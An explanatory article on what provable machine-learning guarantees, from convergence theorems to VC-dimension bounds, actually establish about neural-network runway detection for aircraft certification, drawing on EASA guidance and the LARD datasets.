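# Provable Guarantees for Machine Learning Training and What They Establish About Aircraft Perception

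## Guarantees and the aircraft camera system

A provable guarantee for machine learning is a theorem about a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of hand-written rules. These theorems come from a branch of mathematics called learning theory. Some guarantee that a training procedure reaches a low error on its training examples, and others limit how much worse the trained model can do on new examples. Others guarantee that a small change to an input cannot alter the output, or that a method gives each prediction a region that contains the truth at a stated rate.

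Aviation engineers are interested in these results because they now build neural networks that find runways or other aircraft in camera images. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called weights, and engineers can't check it line by line as they would ordinary flight software. They would welcome a theorem as a substitute, provided it covers the network used on the aircraft.

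### Learning from examples

One example is a network that locates the runway in images from a forward-looking camera while the aircraft approaches to land. Its developers start with pairs of an image x and a label y, which gives the correct pixel positions of the runway's four corners. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) describe supervised learning as using such pairs, which may contain some noise, to search for an approximation to a function too complex to implement directly. Many people can point to the corners in an image, but no engineer can write down the rule that computes them from several hundred thousand pixel values.

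A loss function measures how far the network's answer is from the label. Training lowers the average loss over the examples, usually by gradient descent, which computes how the loss L would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. In symbols, one step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size and ∇L(w) is the list of slopes. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

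*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), distinguishes training data from validation data, which developers use to tune the model, and test data, which they use to evaluate it afterwards. The report covers only static models, whose weights stay fixed once training ends. This restriction matters because a theorem about one set of weights no longer applies when the weights change.

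To state a guarantee one also has to say what counts as an error. Suppose an image is wrong if any predicted corner lies more than five pixels from its true position, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong image and 0 otherwise. The training error of a network f on n training images is then

(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

which is just the fraction it gets wrong. If the network fails on 144 of 14,433 training images, its training error is 1.0 per cent. Anyone with the data can compute this.

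The true error is the probability that the network is wrong on a new image drawn from a probability distribution D. One can think of D as a procedure that picks an airport, the aircraft's position and attitude, and the light, then produces an image. Nobody can compute the true error exactly, because that would require every image the procedure could produce. The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error. A network with enough weights can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on others, so the gap can be large.

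Most of the theorems assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each image comes from a fresh run of the entire process that generates the data, and that this process never changes. Consecutive video frames violate this assumption, and so do hundreds of pictures of one runway.

### Four questions to put to a guarantee

The theorems can be compared by their object (the training procedure, the trained model or a single prediction), their source of randomness, their assumptions and their conclusions. The table compares an example statement of each kind of theorem in this way, using invented numbers.

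| Kind, with its conclusion | Object | What is random | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence: "Training brings the average loss below 0.01 within 10,000 steps." | The training procedure | The starting weights, and the order of the examples if the procedure shuffles them | Conditions on the loss and the step size, often also a very wide network |
| Generalisation bound: "With probability at least 99 per cent, true error exceeds training error by at most 3 percentage points." | The trained model, often along with every other model that training could have returned | The draw of the training images | Training images and new images are i.i.d. from one distribution |
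| Held-out test: "With confidence 99 per cent, the true error is below 1 per cent." | One trained model, fixed before the test | The draw of the test images | Test images are i.i.d. from the distribution of interest, and played no part in training or choosing the model |
| Coverage: "The enlarged box contains the whole runway with probability at least 95 per cent." | A single prediction | The new image, together with the images that set the enlargement | All these images are exchangeable: any order of them is equally likely |
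| Robustness certificate: "Changing each pixel by up to 2 brightness levels moves no predicted corner by more than 3 pixels." | A single prediction, at one given image | Nothing, in the basic form | The actual disturbance lies inside the stated set, and the computer performs the arithmetic that the proof describes |

The percentages in the table do not mean the same thing. The 99 per cent in the generalisation bound refers to the collection of training data, not to the chance that the network gets the next image right. If a hundred teams each gathered their own training images and trained their own network, the bound would fail for at most one of them on average, and that team would have no sign of the failure. The 1 per cent probability of failure is the confidence parameter δ.

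Coverage applies to the next image, but as an average over all the images that might come next. Coverage of 95 per cent overall can mean 99 per cent at close range and 91 per cent far out, if the two are equally common. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of guarantee to the boxes a detector draws around runways. The paper contrasts it with the detector's confidence score for each box, which often doesn't match the real uncertainty and carries no statistical guarantee.

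The robustness certificate is the narrowest of these guarantees, although it looks like the strongest because it involves no chance. The example statement holds for one image and limits how far the network's answer can move under small disturbances. If the network put the runway in the wrong place to begin with, the certificate shows that it will keep doing so under those disturbances. The convergence theorem alone establishes nothing about images outside the training set.

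### From camera to guidance

The network is one part of a larger system. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses a visual landing system by the Swiss company Daedalean as one of the worked examples in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The system is for small general-aviation aircraft landing on hard-surface runways by day in good visibility.

A camera on the nose takes an image, and conventional software prepares it. A neural network finds the runway, and the system crops the image around it. From this crop, a network computes the runway's geometry, in practice its corners. The system then determines the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. Conventional geometry can supply the pose from the corners because the runway's real dimensions are on record. A filter combines successive poses and damps the jumps between them. The system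 then calculates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the intended glide path, and how far above or below it, and shows the pilot these deviations much as a radio-based instrument landing system would. Separate functions monitor the sensors and the image, decide whether to enable the output, and signal when the crew should abandon the landing.

Only two of these functions, finding the runway and computing its geometry, run on neural networks. A theorem about a network therefore applies to the middle of the chain, and extending its conclusion to the flight path requires analyzing the pose calculation and the filter as well.

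A general-purpose accuracy score can miss details that determine how errors pass from one stage to the next. The usual measure for a detected box is intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 4,500 square pixels and the union is 5,500, giving a ratio of 0.82, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. But a crop cut exactly to the predicted box loses at least one runway corner, because a tight box touches a corner on every side. Zouzou and colleagues note that pose estimation becomes unreliable when fewer than three corners are visible, and they therefore also require the predicted box to contain the whole true box. A guarantee proved for the 0.5 threshold would be valid but would not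 count the lost corner as a failure.

Traffic detection, the second use case that EASA and Daedalean studied together, uses a network to find other aircraft. The theorems also apply, but the steps after the network differ because there is no surveyed object on the ground from which to compute a pose.

### The operational design domain

Every statement about true error refers to a distribution, and an aircraft maker has to tie that distribution to real flying. The maker does this through the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions in which the learned component is meant to work. EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system, which engineers describe in less detail. For the landing system, the operational domain includes altitude, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, and the ODD adds image properties such as brightness and contrast.

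EASA defines an ODD as giving both a range and a distribution for each parameter. The distribution matters because the same network can have different error rates over the same range. Suppose a detector errs on 0.1 per cent of images when the aircraft is within 2° of the centreline and on 5 per cent when it is between 2° and 3° off. If the approach angles are spread evenly over ±3°, the true error is 1.7 per cent. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°, cut off at ±3°, it is 0.3 per cent.

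Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that the operational design domain (ODD) and the distribution behind the training data are in principle unrelated. An image can satisfy every condition in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training set. Developers gather data to represent the ODD, and it is then common to assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

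### The LARD dataset

Real approach images with exact labels are scarce, so much of the public research on runway detection relies on one synthetic dataset. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) published the first version in *LARD*, short for Landing Approach Runway Detection. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports, plus 103 frames from videos of real landings in which people marked the runway corners by hand.

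The synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders satellite imagery from any chosen viewpoint. Camera poses are sampled from a cone of plausible approach positions and attitudes, between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. Labelling takes almost no manual work because the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners are recorded only once. For every image, one matrix converts those coordinates into the camera's frame and another projects them onto the image plane. The conditions are favourable, with clear daylight, a fully visible runway with standard threshold markings, and only one runway whose approach cone contains the aircraft.

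*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to about 110,000 images from five sources: three providers of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. It covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, most of them with several runways. The images still show only good weather. The approach segment now runs from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway threshold, with the aircraft within 3° of the centreline on either side. For each runway, the researchers drew ten random poses in each of three distance bands and rendered them in all five sources. About half the airports are for training and the rest for testing, so no test runway appears in training.

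The images are 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view. Given this geometry, a 45-metre-wide runway covers fewer than 7 pixels across at 6,000 metres and about 140 at 280 metres. At the longer distance, each pixel spans nearly 7 metres at the runway. Label accuracy becomes the concern at 280 metres, where a survey error of 3 metres shifts a corner sideways by about 9 pixels. Bougacha and colleagues found that errors of a few metres were common in the open database of runway corners they started with, and they recalibrated the coordinates separately for each image source.

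Whether a detection counts as an error can also depend on where the written domain ends. One of their detectors, trained only on runways inside the ODD, reached an average precision of 0.967 on such runways. (Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed runways and false detections.) With the same outputs, the detector scored only 0.908 when the evaluation also required it to detect runways just beyond the boundary.

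LARD fits the i.i.d. assumption poorly. The first training set has roughly 450 images per runway, and Ducoffe and colleagues warn that more would bring "low independence between each image" and overfitting. For judging how a network will perform at an airport it was not trained on, the relevant sample size is closer to 16 airports than to 14,433 images. The second version improves this considerably, with around 130 training airports, but its five renderings of one pose are hardly independent draws. It also excludes airports with poor satellite pictures and images with badly degraded markings. This filtering is sensible, but it means that a theorem applied to LARD concerns the filtered distribution, where worn markings are rarer than pilots would find them.

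### Failures per flight hour

Aviation authorities set their targets in other units. For large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US regulator, the FAA, grades failure conditions by their effect and sets an acceptable average probability per flight hour for each grade.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Objective per flight hour | Equivalent to at most one in |
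|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 1 billion hours |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together, divided among about 100 failure conditions that could each be fatal. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines, and meeting them is not always enough. It separately requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe.

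EASA believes the Daedalean system, which only displays information to a pilot, could contribute to failures graded as high as hazardous. It expects more severe failures if a designer connects the system to an autopilot. That aircraft class has its own rules, so the table's figures are only a rough guide, but they are still far from those in learning theory, where a true error of 1 per cent is a respectable result.

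The two cannot be compared directly, however, because error in learning theory is measured per example, while failures in aviation are measured per hour of flight. Suppose the camera supplies ten images a second and the aircraft flies at 70 metres per second. The LARD approach segment then lasts 82 seconds and yields about 820 images, of which a network with a true error of 1 per cent gets about eight wrong. If those eight errors are scattered over the approach, the filter might remove them without any effect on the guidance. But if they occur in a row 300 metres from the threshold, the network gives a false position for most of a second just before landing. The true error is 1 per cent in both cases, so converting it into a failure rate also requires evidence from held-out tests about how errors cluster.

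## Convergence of training

A convergence theorem concerns how fast gradient descent reduces the training loss. Developers can check this more simply by training the network and looking at the loss. The theorems are therefore useful mainly if they explain why training succeeds, and if that success implies something about the network's behaviour in flight.

### Reaching a flat point

Plain gradient descent uses every training image for each step. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice in practice, estimates the slopes from a small random batch. With LARD's 14,433 training images and batches of 32, one pass over the data gives 451 approximate steps instead of one exact step.

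Let F(w) be the average training loss at weights w, and F* the lowest value it can approach. The basic theorem requires a smooth loss, one whose slopes don't change too abruptly. For some number L (from here on the smoothness constant, not the loss) and any two weight settings w and v,

‖∇F(w) − ∇F(v)‖ ≤ L‖w − v‖,

where the double bars denote length. L thus caps the curvature of the loss, which gives

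F(v) ≤ F(w) + ∇F(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖².

Now let v be the result of one gradient step, w − η∇F(w). Substituting it gives

F(v) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇F(w)‖².

The loss is certain to fall as long as the step size η is below 2/L and the slope is not already zero. With η = 1/L, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇F(w)‖²/(2L). All T steps together can't lower it by more than F(w₀) − F*, where w₀ is the starting point, so the T squared gradient norms add up to at most 2L(F(w₀) − F*). The smallest of them is no larger than their average:

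smallest ‖∇F(w)‖² in T steps ≤ 2L(F(w₀) − F*)/T.

Suppose L is 200 and the loss starts 2 above its lowest value. After 10,000 steps, at least one visited point has a squared gradient norm of 0.08 or less, so its gradient norm is at most about 0.28. Guaranteeing a norm ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

The result is weaker for stochastic gradient descent. If the batch gradients equal the full gradient on average and have variance σ², the same argument with η ≤ 1/L bounds the average expected squared gradient norm by 2(F(w₀) − F*)/(ηT) + ηLσ². The second term does not shrink with more steps. A smaller η reduces it but increases the first term, and choosing η to balance the two terms gives a bound that falls like 1/√T instead of 1/T.

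Either way, the theorem guarantees only a nearly flat point, which may be far from the lowest loss. Many image networks use units called ReLUs, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If every unit in the last hidden layer receives a negative input for every training image, they all output zero and the network predicts the same four corners each time. If those are the average corner positions, the squared-error loss has zero slope in every weight. Gradient descent then stops at a useless detector, even though the theorem's guarantee is met.

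### Reaching a global minimum

An extra assumption can rule out such dead ends. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which two mathematicians published separately in 1963, requires a positive number μ such that, at every w,

½‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μ(F(w) − F*).

The slope can then vanish only where the loss is at its minimum. Combined with the guaranteed drop per step, the condition gives

F(next w) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(F(w) − F*),

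so the excess loss shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Optimisation researchers call this linear convergence. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, showed that the condition is weaker than the main alternatives that others had proposed for proving such rates. It doesn't even require a bowl-shaped loss: x² + 3 sin²(x) satisfies it despite its ripples.

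The rate depends heavily on μ. With L = 200, cutting the excess loss by a factor of 100 takes 459 steps when μ = 2 and about 460,000 when μ = 0.002. In their ten-year retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) acknowledge that μ can be arbitrarily small and that the condition is hard to verify. They also state that the condition cannot hold everywhere for standard neural networks, because their losses have flat points that are not global minima. The network with the silent last layer is an example.

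The condition may still hold along the path that training takes. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, starts from a short calculation that shows how. Let r list the differences between the network's outputs and the labels over all training images, and let the loss be F = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every weight. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, so

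‖∇F‖² = rᵀ(JJᵀ)r ≥ 2λF,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix JJᵀ. This is the PL inequality with λ in place of μ and a minimum loss of zero, except that λ changes as the weights move. The matrix JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). In a very wide network so many weights contribute to each output that each one needs to move only a little, and the kernel hardly changes during training. If λ starts above zero and stays there, the loss falls to zero at a linear rate.

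Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, turned this idea into a theorem for networks with many layers. They assume random starting weights, inputs scaled to length 1, and a minimum distance φ between any two inputs. If each layer is wide enough, both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent reach a global minimum of the training loss. The number of steps grows polynomially with the number of examples n, the depth and 1/φ. The result also covers convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

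These convergence proofs require wide networks. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) compares the width requirements of several proofs, including one by Du and colleagues for networks with a single hidden layer, and reduces them for deep networks. A later proof by Nguyen requires only one wide layer. The last column of the table uses LARD's 14,433 images as the dataset size and sets every other factor to 1, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

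| Proof | Setting | Width grows like | For n = 14,433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer | n⁶ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Many layers | n²⁴ | 7 × 10⁹⁹ |
| Zou and Gu | Many layers, gradient descent | n⁸ | 2 × 10³³ |
| Zou and Gu | Many layers, stochastic gradient descent | n¹⁷ | 5 × 10⁷⁰ |
| Nguyen | One wide layer, random start | n³ | 3 × 10¹² |
| Nguyen | One wide layer, specially chosen start | n | 14,433 |

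The omitted factors further increase the required width for runway images, because hundreds of pictures of one runway look alike, which makes φ small. A φ of 0.1 multiplies the width Zou and Gu require for gradient descent by 10,000 and the width Allen-Zhu and colleagues require by 100 million.

Real networks can fit their training data at far smaller sizes than the proofs require. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units to 100 per cent accuracy on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) notes that, in practice, training seems to fit the data perfectly once the weights outnumber the examples by a constant factor. Its own proof, for networks with one hidden layer, needs more weights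 than the square of the number of examples. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the polynomials in their bounds may be too large for practical use, and attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of ReLUs.

Very wide networks also behave differently from the ones engineers build. Wang (2026) points out in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* that a network in the NTK regime acts almost like a linear model around its starting weights and does not learn meaningful features. A runway detector has to learn features such as edges and threshold markings, so a proof that relies on features staying nearly fixed leaves out much of what happens in its training.

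Wang's own theorem avoids the NTK regime and covers a broad family of architectures, including transformers. For almost every starting point, gradient descent comes close to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. Only one layer has to be wider than n times d, where d is the dimension of the inputs and outputs. If d counts only the eight corner coordinates, that layer needs more than 115,464 units. Images would need far more, because Wang's setting gives the inputs the same dimension as the outputs. The theorem also assumes activation functions smoother than ReLUs, and exact gradients instead of estimates from batches. The factor that plays the role of μ stays positive at every step but can shrink during training, so there may be no fixed linear rate. Like the older results, the theorem ties the step size to 1/L.

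### Training at the edge of stability

Researchers can easily test that last premise by measuring the sharpness, S, during training. S is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction, given by the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives.

On the simple loss ½Sx², where S is the sharpness, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, which is 200 for η = 0.01, x diverges. At a sharpness of 190, the multiplier is −0.9, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks. At 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times its original size. One would therefore expect the sharpness to stay below 2/η in successful training.

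The sharpness usually doesn't stay below 2/η during training, where η is the step size. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many kinds of network with exact gradients and found that the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. The loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. When they cut the step size partway through training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold.

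Staying below the threshold is possible but slow. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 along the path that infinitely small steps would take, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the threshold, the step size would have to be less than 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues conclude that proofs which assume smoothness cannot describe gradient descent at any reasonable step size, even if the assumption only has to hold near the training path.

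Why doesn't training blow up? Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, build on an explanation that uses the third derivatives of the loss. Suppose the weights jump back and forth between w + xu and w − xu, where u is the most sharply curved direction. The average of the two gradients is approximately

∇F(w) + (x²/2)∇S(w).

The second term is the slope of the sharpness itself. Gradient descent moves against this slope, so the oscillation pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature, and the push gets stronger as the oscillation grows. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation dies down and the sharpness can rise again. This reasoning leads to an equation for the smoothed path of training, along which the loss falls steadily. The equation accurately predicts the smoothed loss curves of real networks, but its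 derivation is informal and covers only exact gradients.

Convergence proofs exist for much simpler losses. *Product-Stability* (2026) lists earlier results for losses such as (xy − a)², which have only two parameters, and adds a proof of convergence while the sharpness stays very close to 2/η. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) treats least-squares problems with more parameters than data points. These results show that gradient descent can converge at the edge of stability, but a runway detector has millions of weights and a far more complicated loss.

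Developers often train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides each weight's step by the square root of the second average. The relevant curvature for Adam is the curvature after this rescaling. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold for this curvature as 2(1 + β₁)/(η(1 − β₁)), where β₁ sets how long past gradients count. At the common setting of β₁ = 0.9, the threshold is 38/η, which is 19 times higher than at β₁ = 0, where only the current gradient counts.

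Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, explain why Adam stays near its threshold. When the rescaled curvature along the direction of travel is too high, the weights overshoot and the gradients grow. The running average of squared gradients grows with them, which shortens the steps and lowers the rescaled curvature. Below the threshold, the gradients shrink, the steps lengthen, and the rescaled curvature rises again. They prove this for Adam on simple quadratic losses, although with momentum some exceptional paths can stay above the threshold and still converge. For general losses, they analyze only Adam without momentum. In experiments on networks up to the size of the language model GPT-2 medium, they also observed successive gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions, as predicted.

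This changes when training uses batches. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that the curvature ended at 91 to 100 per cent of the threshold in all 24 runs of modified versions of Adam with exact gradients, but stayed well below it with batches of 1,000 images. None of these results covers a full-sized detector trained on batches with Adam at the usual step sizes, which is how an engineer would probably train one.

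### Random labels

Even if a complete convergence theorem existed and the runway network met all its conditions, the theorem would not show that the network had learned to find runways. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes this clear. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that the images contained no information about the labels, and trained the same networks with the same settings.

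| Small Inception network, 1.65 million weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, 9.78 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. It still reached about 90 per cent with the usual measures against overfitting.

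The wide-network theorems are consistent with this. Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that the inputs are distinct and the labels bounded, but not that the labels are related to the inputs. If someone shuffled the LARD labels so that every image had another image's corner positions, a wide enough network would fit them with the same guarantee, and on a new approach it would put the runway in an arbitrary place. The experiment shows that networks which generalise well do not come from a simple class of models, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses what this means for generalisation bounds.

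A milder form of the memorisation seen with shuffled labels could happen unnoticed in ordinary training. The first LARD training set covers so few airports that a network could lower its loss by recognising a coastline or a group of hangars and memorising where the runway lies relative to them. The training loss would be very low, and the problem would show up only on images from other airports.

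### Equal test scores, different networks

Testing on other airports exposes a network that has memorised its training set, but it can't always distinguish between networks that pass. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

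D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. Their accuracy on the standard test images was nearly identical, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then tested the copies on distorted images. On heavily pixelated ones, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

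Average scores also did not show how often copies disagreed about individual images. Two copies gave different answers on 16 per cent of the standard test images and on 51 per cent of ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. A much larger model, first trained on 300 million images, did better, but its copies still disagreed on 6 per cent of the standard images and 25 per cent of ObjectNet.

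The closest parallel to an aircraft camera comes from medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again varying only the random starting point of the final training stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. Performance varied more from network to network on photographs from a fifth type than on the standard test set. Two networks had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The test set for the fifth camera had only 287 images, but the increase in variation was statistically significant.

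A runway detector could have the same problem with a new lens or sensor, or with worn paint. One copy might locate the corners mainly from the threshold markings, and another mainly from the contrast between asphalt and grass. Nearly all LARD images contain both cues, so the two copies could have the same test score. On a runway with faded markings, the first might fail while the second works. If each copy fails on 1 per cent of the test images, one can succeed where the other fails on at most 2 per cent of them. This limit does not apply to kinds of images that are missing from the test set.

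Convergence theory can't determine which copy of the detector the developer gets. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, notes that even under the PL condition the loss may have more than one minimiser, and a theorem that guarantees the lowest training loss applies equally to all of them. Developers can check how much the copies differ by training several with different seeds and comparing them on conditions kept out of training. LARD 2.0 would allow this, because developers could leave one of its five image sources out of training. The comparison shows how much the detector's behaviour varies with the seed, which is also relevant to EASA's objective on the stability of learning algorithms. But evidence for one copy does not carry over to another, so a developer who retrains the detector with a new seed has to repeat the stress tests, even if the training images and the test score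 are unchanged.

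## Generalisation bounds from model size

A low training error is useful only if the true error is close to it. The simplest proofs that the two are close use only the number or variety of models that training could have returned. The fewer there are, the less likely it is that one of them did well on the training images by luck. These proofs assume only that the images are i.i.d., and nothing about what runways look like, but they require an enormous number of images.

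### Counting models

Consider first a single network that someone chose before seeing the images. Each image is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a probability equal to the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that n such tosses look much better than they should:

P(true error − training error > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

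With LARD's 14,433 training images and ε = 0.01, this chance is at most 5.6 per cent.

The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training selects the network for its success on these images. Suppose 1,000 useless detectors each get any image right half the time, independently of one another. Each has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all of ten images right, but the chance that at least one of them does so is 62 per cent. A developer who picked that one would see a training error of zero, although its true error is 50 per cent.

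The union bound corrects for this selection. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so with M candidate models the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is at most M exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error − training error ≤ √((ln M + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

for all M models at once, and therefore for whichever one training returns. Learning theorists call such a simultaneous guarantee uniform convergence. With δ = 0.01 and LARD's 14,433 images, the guaranteed gap is 1.3 percentage points for one model, 2.0 for a thousand and 2.5 for a million.

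These figures are calculated as if the images were independent. If only the 16 airports count as independent draws, the gap for a single model rises from 1.3 to 38 percentage points. With the roughly 130 training airports in LARD 2.0, it would be 13 percentage points.

A neural network stored on a computer also belongs to a finite set. If each of its W weights uses 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32W) possible networks, and ln M is about 22W. For a million weights and 14,433 images, the formula gives a vacuous bound on the gap of 28, or 2,800 per cent. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 111,000 images per weight.

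### VC dimension

Counting models fails if the weights can be any real numbers, because M is then infinite. But many of these models give the same answers on any particular set of images, so the number of different patterns of answers may still be small enough to give a useful bound.

A class of models shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern of yes and no on them. Its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set it can shatter. For example, a simple class of rules reports a runway whenever an image's average brightness lies between two limits, a and b. For two images of different brightness, a and b can be chosen to produce any of the four possible patterns. For three images, no choice accepts the darkest and the brightest while rejecting the one in between, so only seven of the eight patterns are possible. This class therefore has d = 2, even though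 there are infinitely many choices of a and b.

Beyond d inputs, the number of patterns grows only polynomially. The Sauer-Shelah lemma limits it to (n + 1)^d on n inputs. On 14,433 images, the brightness rule can produce about 104 million of the 2^14,433 possible patterns.

To use this count in place of M, the proof imagines a second sample of n images. If a model's true error is far above its training error, its error on the second sample will probably be far above it too. Only the patterns on the 2n images then matter, and the union bound runs over those. Up to small constants that differ between textbooks, the result is

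true error − training error ≤ √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n).

For large d the term with δ hardly matters, and the required number of images is roughly proportional to d.

| Guaranteed gap | Images per unit of d | Images for d = 10⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 730 | 7.3 × 10⁹ |
| 0.05 | 3,500 | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 124,000 | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 0.001 | 17 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

A camera that takes ten images a second would need about 3,900 years to collect 1.2 × 10¹² of them. LARD 2.0 has 110,000.

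Sharper versions of the theorem require fewer images, but still too many. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) uses a version without the logarithm, which requires C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² images for some constant C. Even with C = 1, this comes to 10¹¹ images for d = 10⁷ and a gap of 0.01. If some model in the class makes no errors, the requirement grows like d/ε instead, which is still about a billion images before constants.

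### How large d is for a network

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that the largest VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. The theorem covers networks with a yes-or-no output. A network that predicts corner positions can be given such an output by adding a few dozen ReLUs that take the label as an input and compute whether any predicted corner is more than five pixels off, horizontally or vertically.

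Their explicit upper bound for a ten-layer network with 100,000 weights, spread evenly over the layers, is about 11 million. The d = 10⁷ in the table therefore corresponds to a very small network, with a sixteenth as many weights as the small Inception network in the random-label experiment. Counting 32-bit weights gives a tighter bound here. It requires about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ images for a gap of 0.01, which is a hundredth of the number the VC bound requires but still 100,000 times the size of LARD 2.0.

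The lower bound shows why a better estimate of d would not help much. Bartlett and colleagues construct networks that store arbitrary labels in the binary digits of the first-layer weights and read them out with the later layers. A bound that depends only on the architecture has to cover such networks, even though nobody expects gradient descent to produce one from runway images.

Mathematicians, often with AI, proved several new results about VC dimension in 2026. The most notable concerns sample compression, which means storing a few training examples from which a fixed rule can rebuild a model that labels the whole training set correctly. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that every class of VC dimension d has such a scheme with on the order of d² log² d examples, where the best earlier general bound was exponential in d. An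 AI system at Google found the proof autonomously. The result settles a question that had been open for decades, but it doesn't reduce the number of runway images needed, since for d = 10⁷ the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ stored examples even with its constant set to 1. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) lists the stronger conjecture, that a multiple of d examples is enough, as still open.

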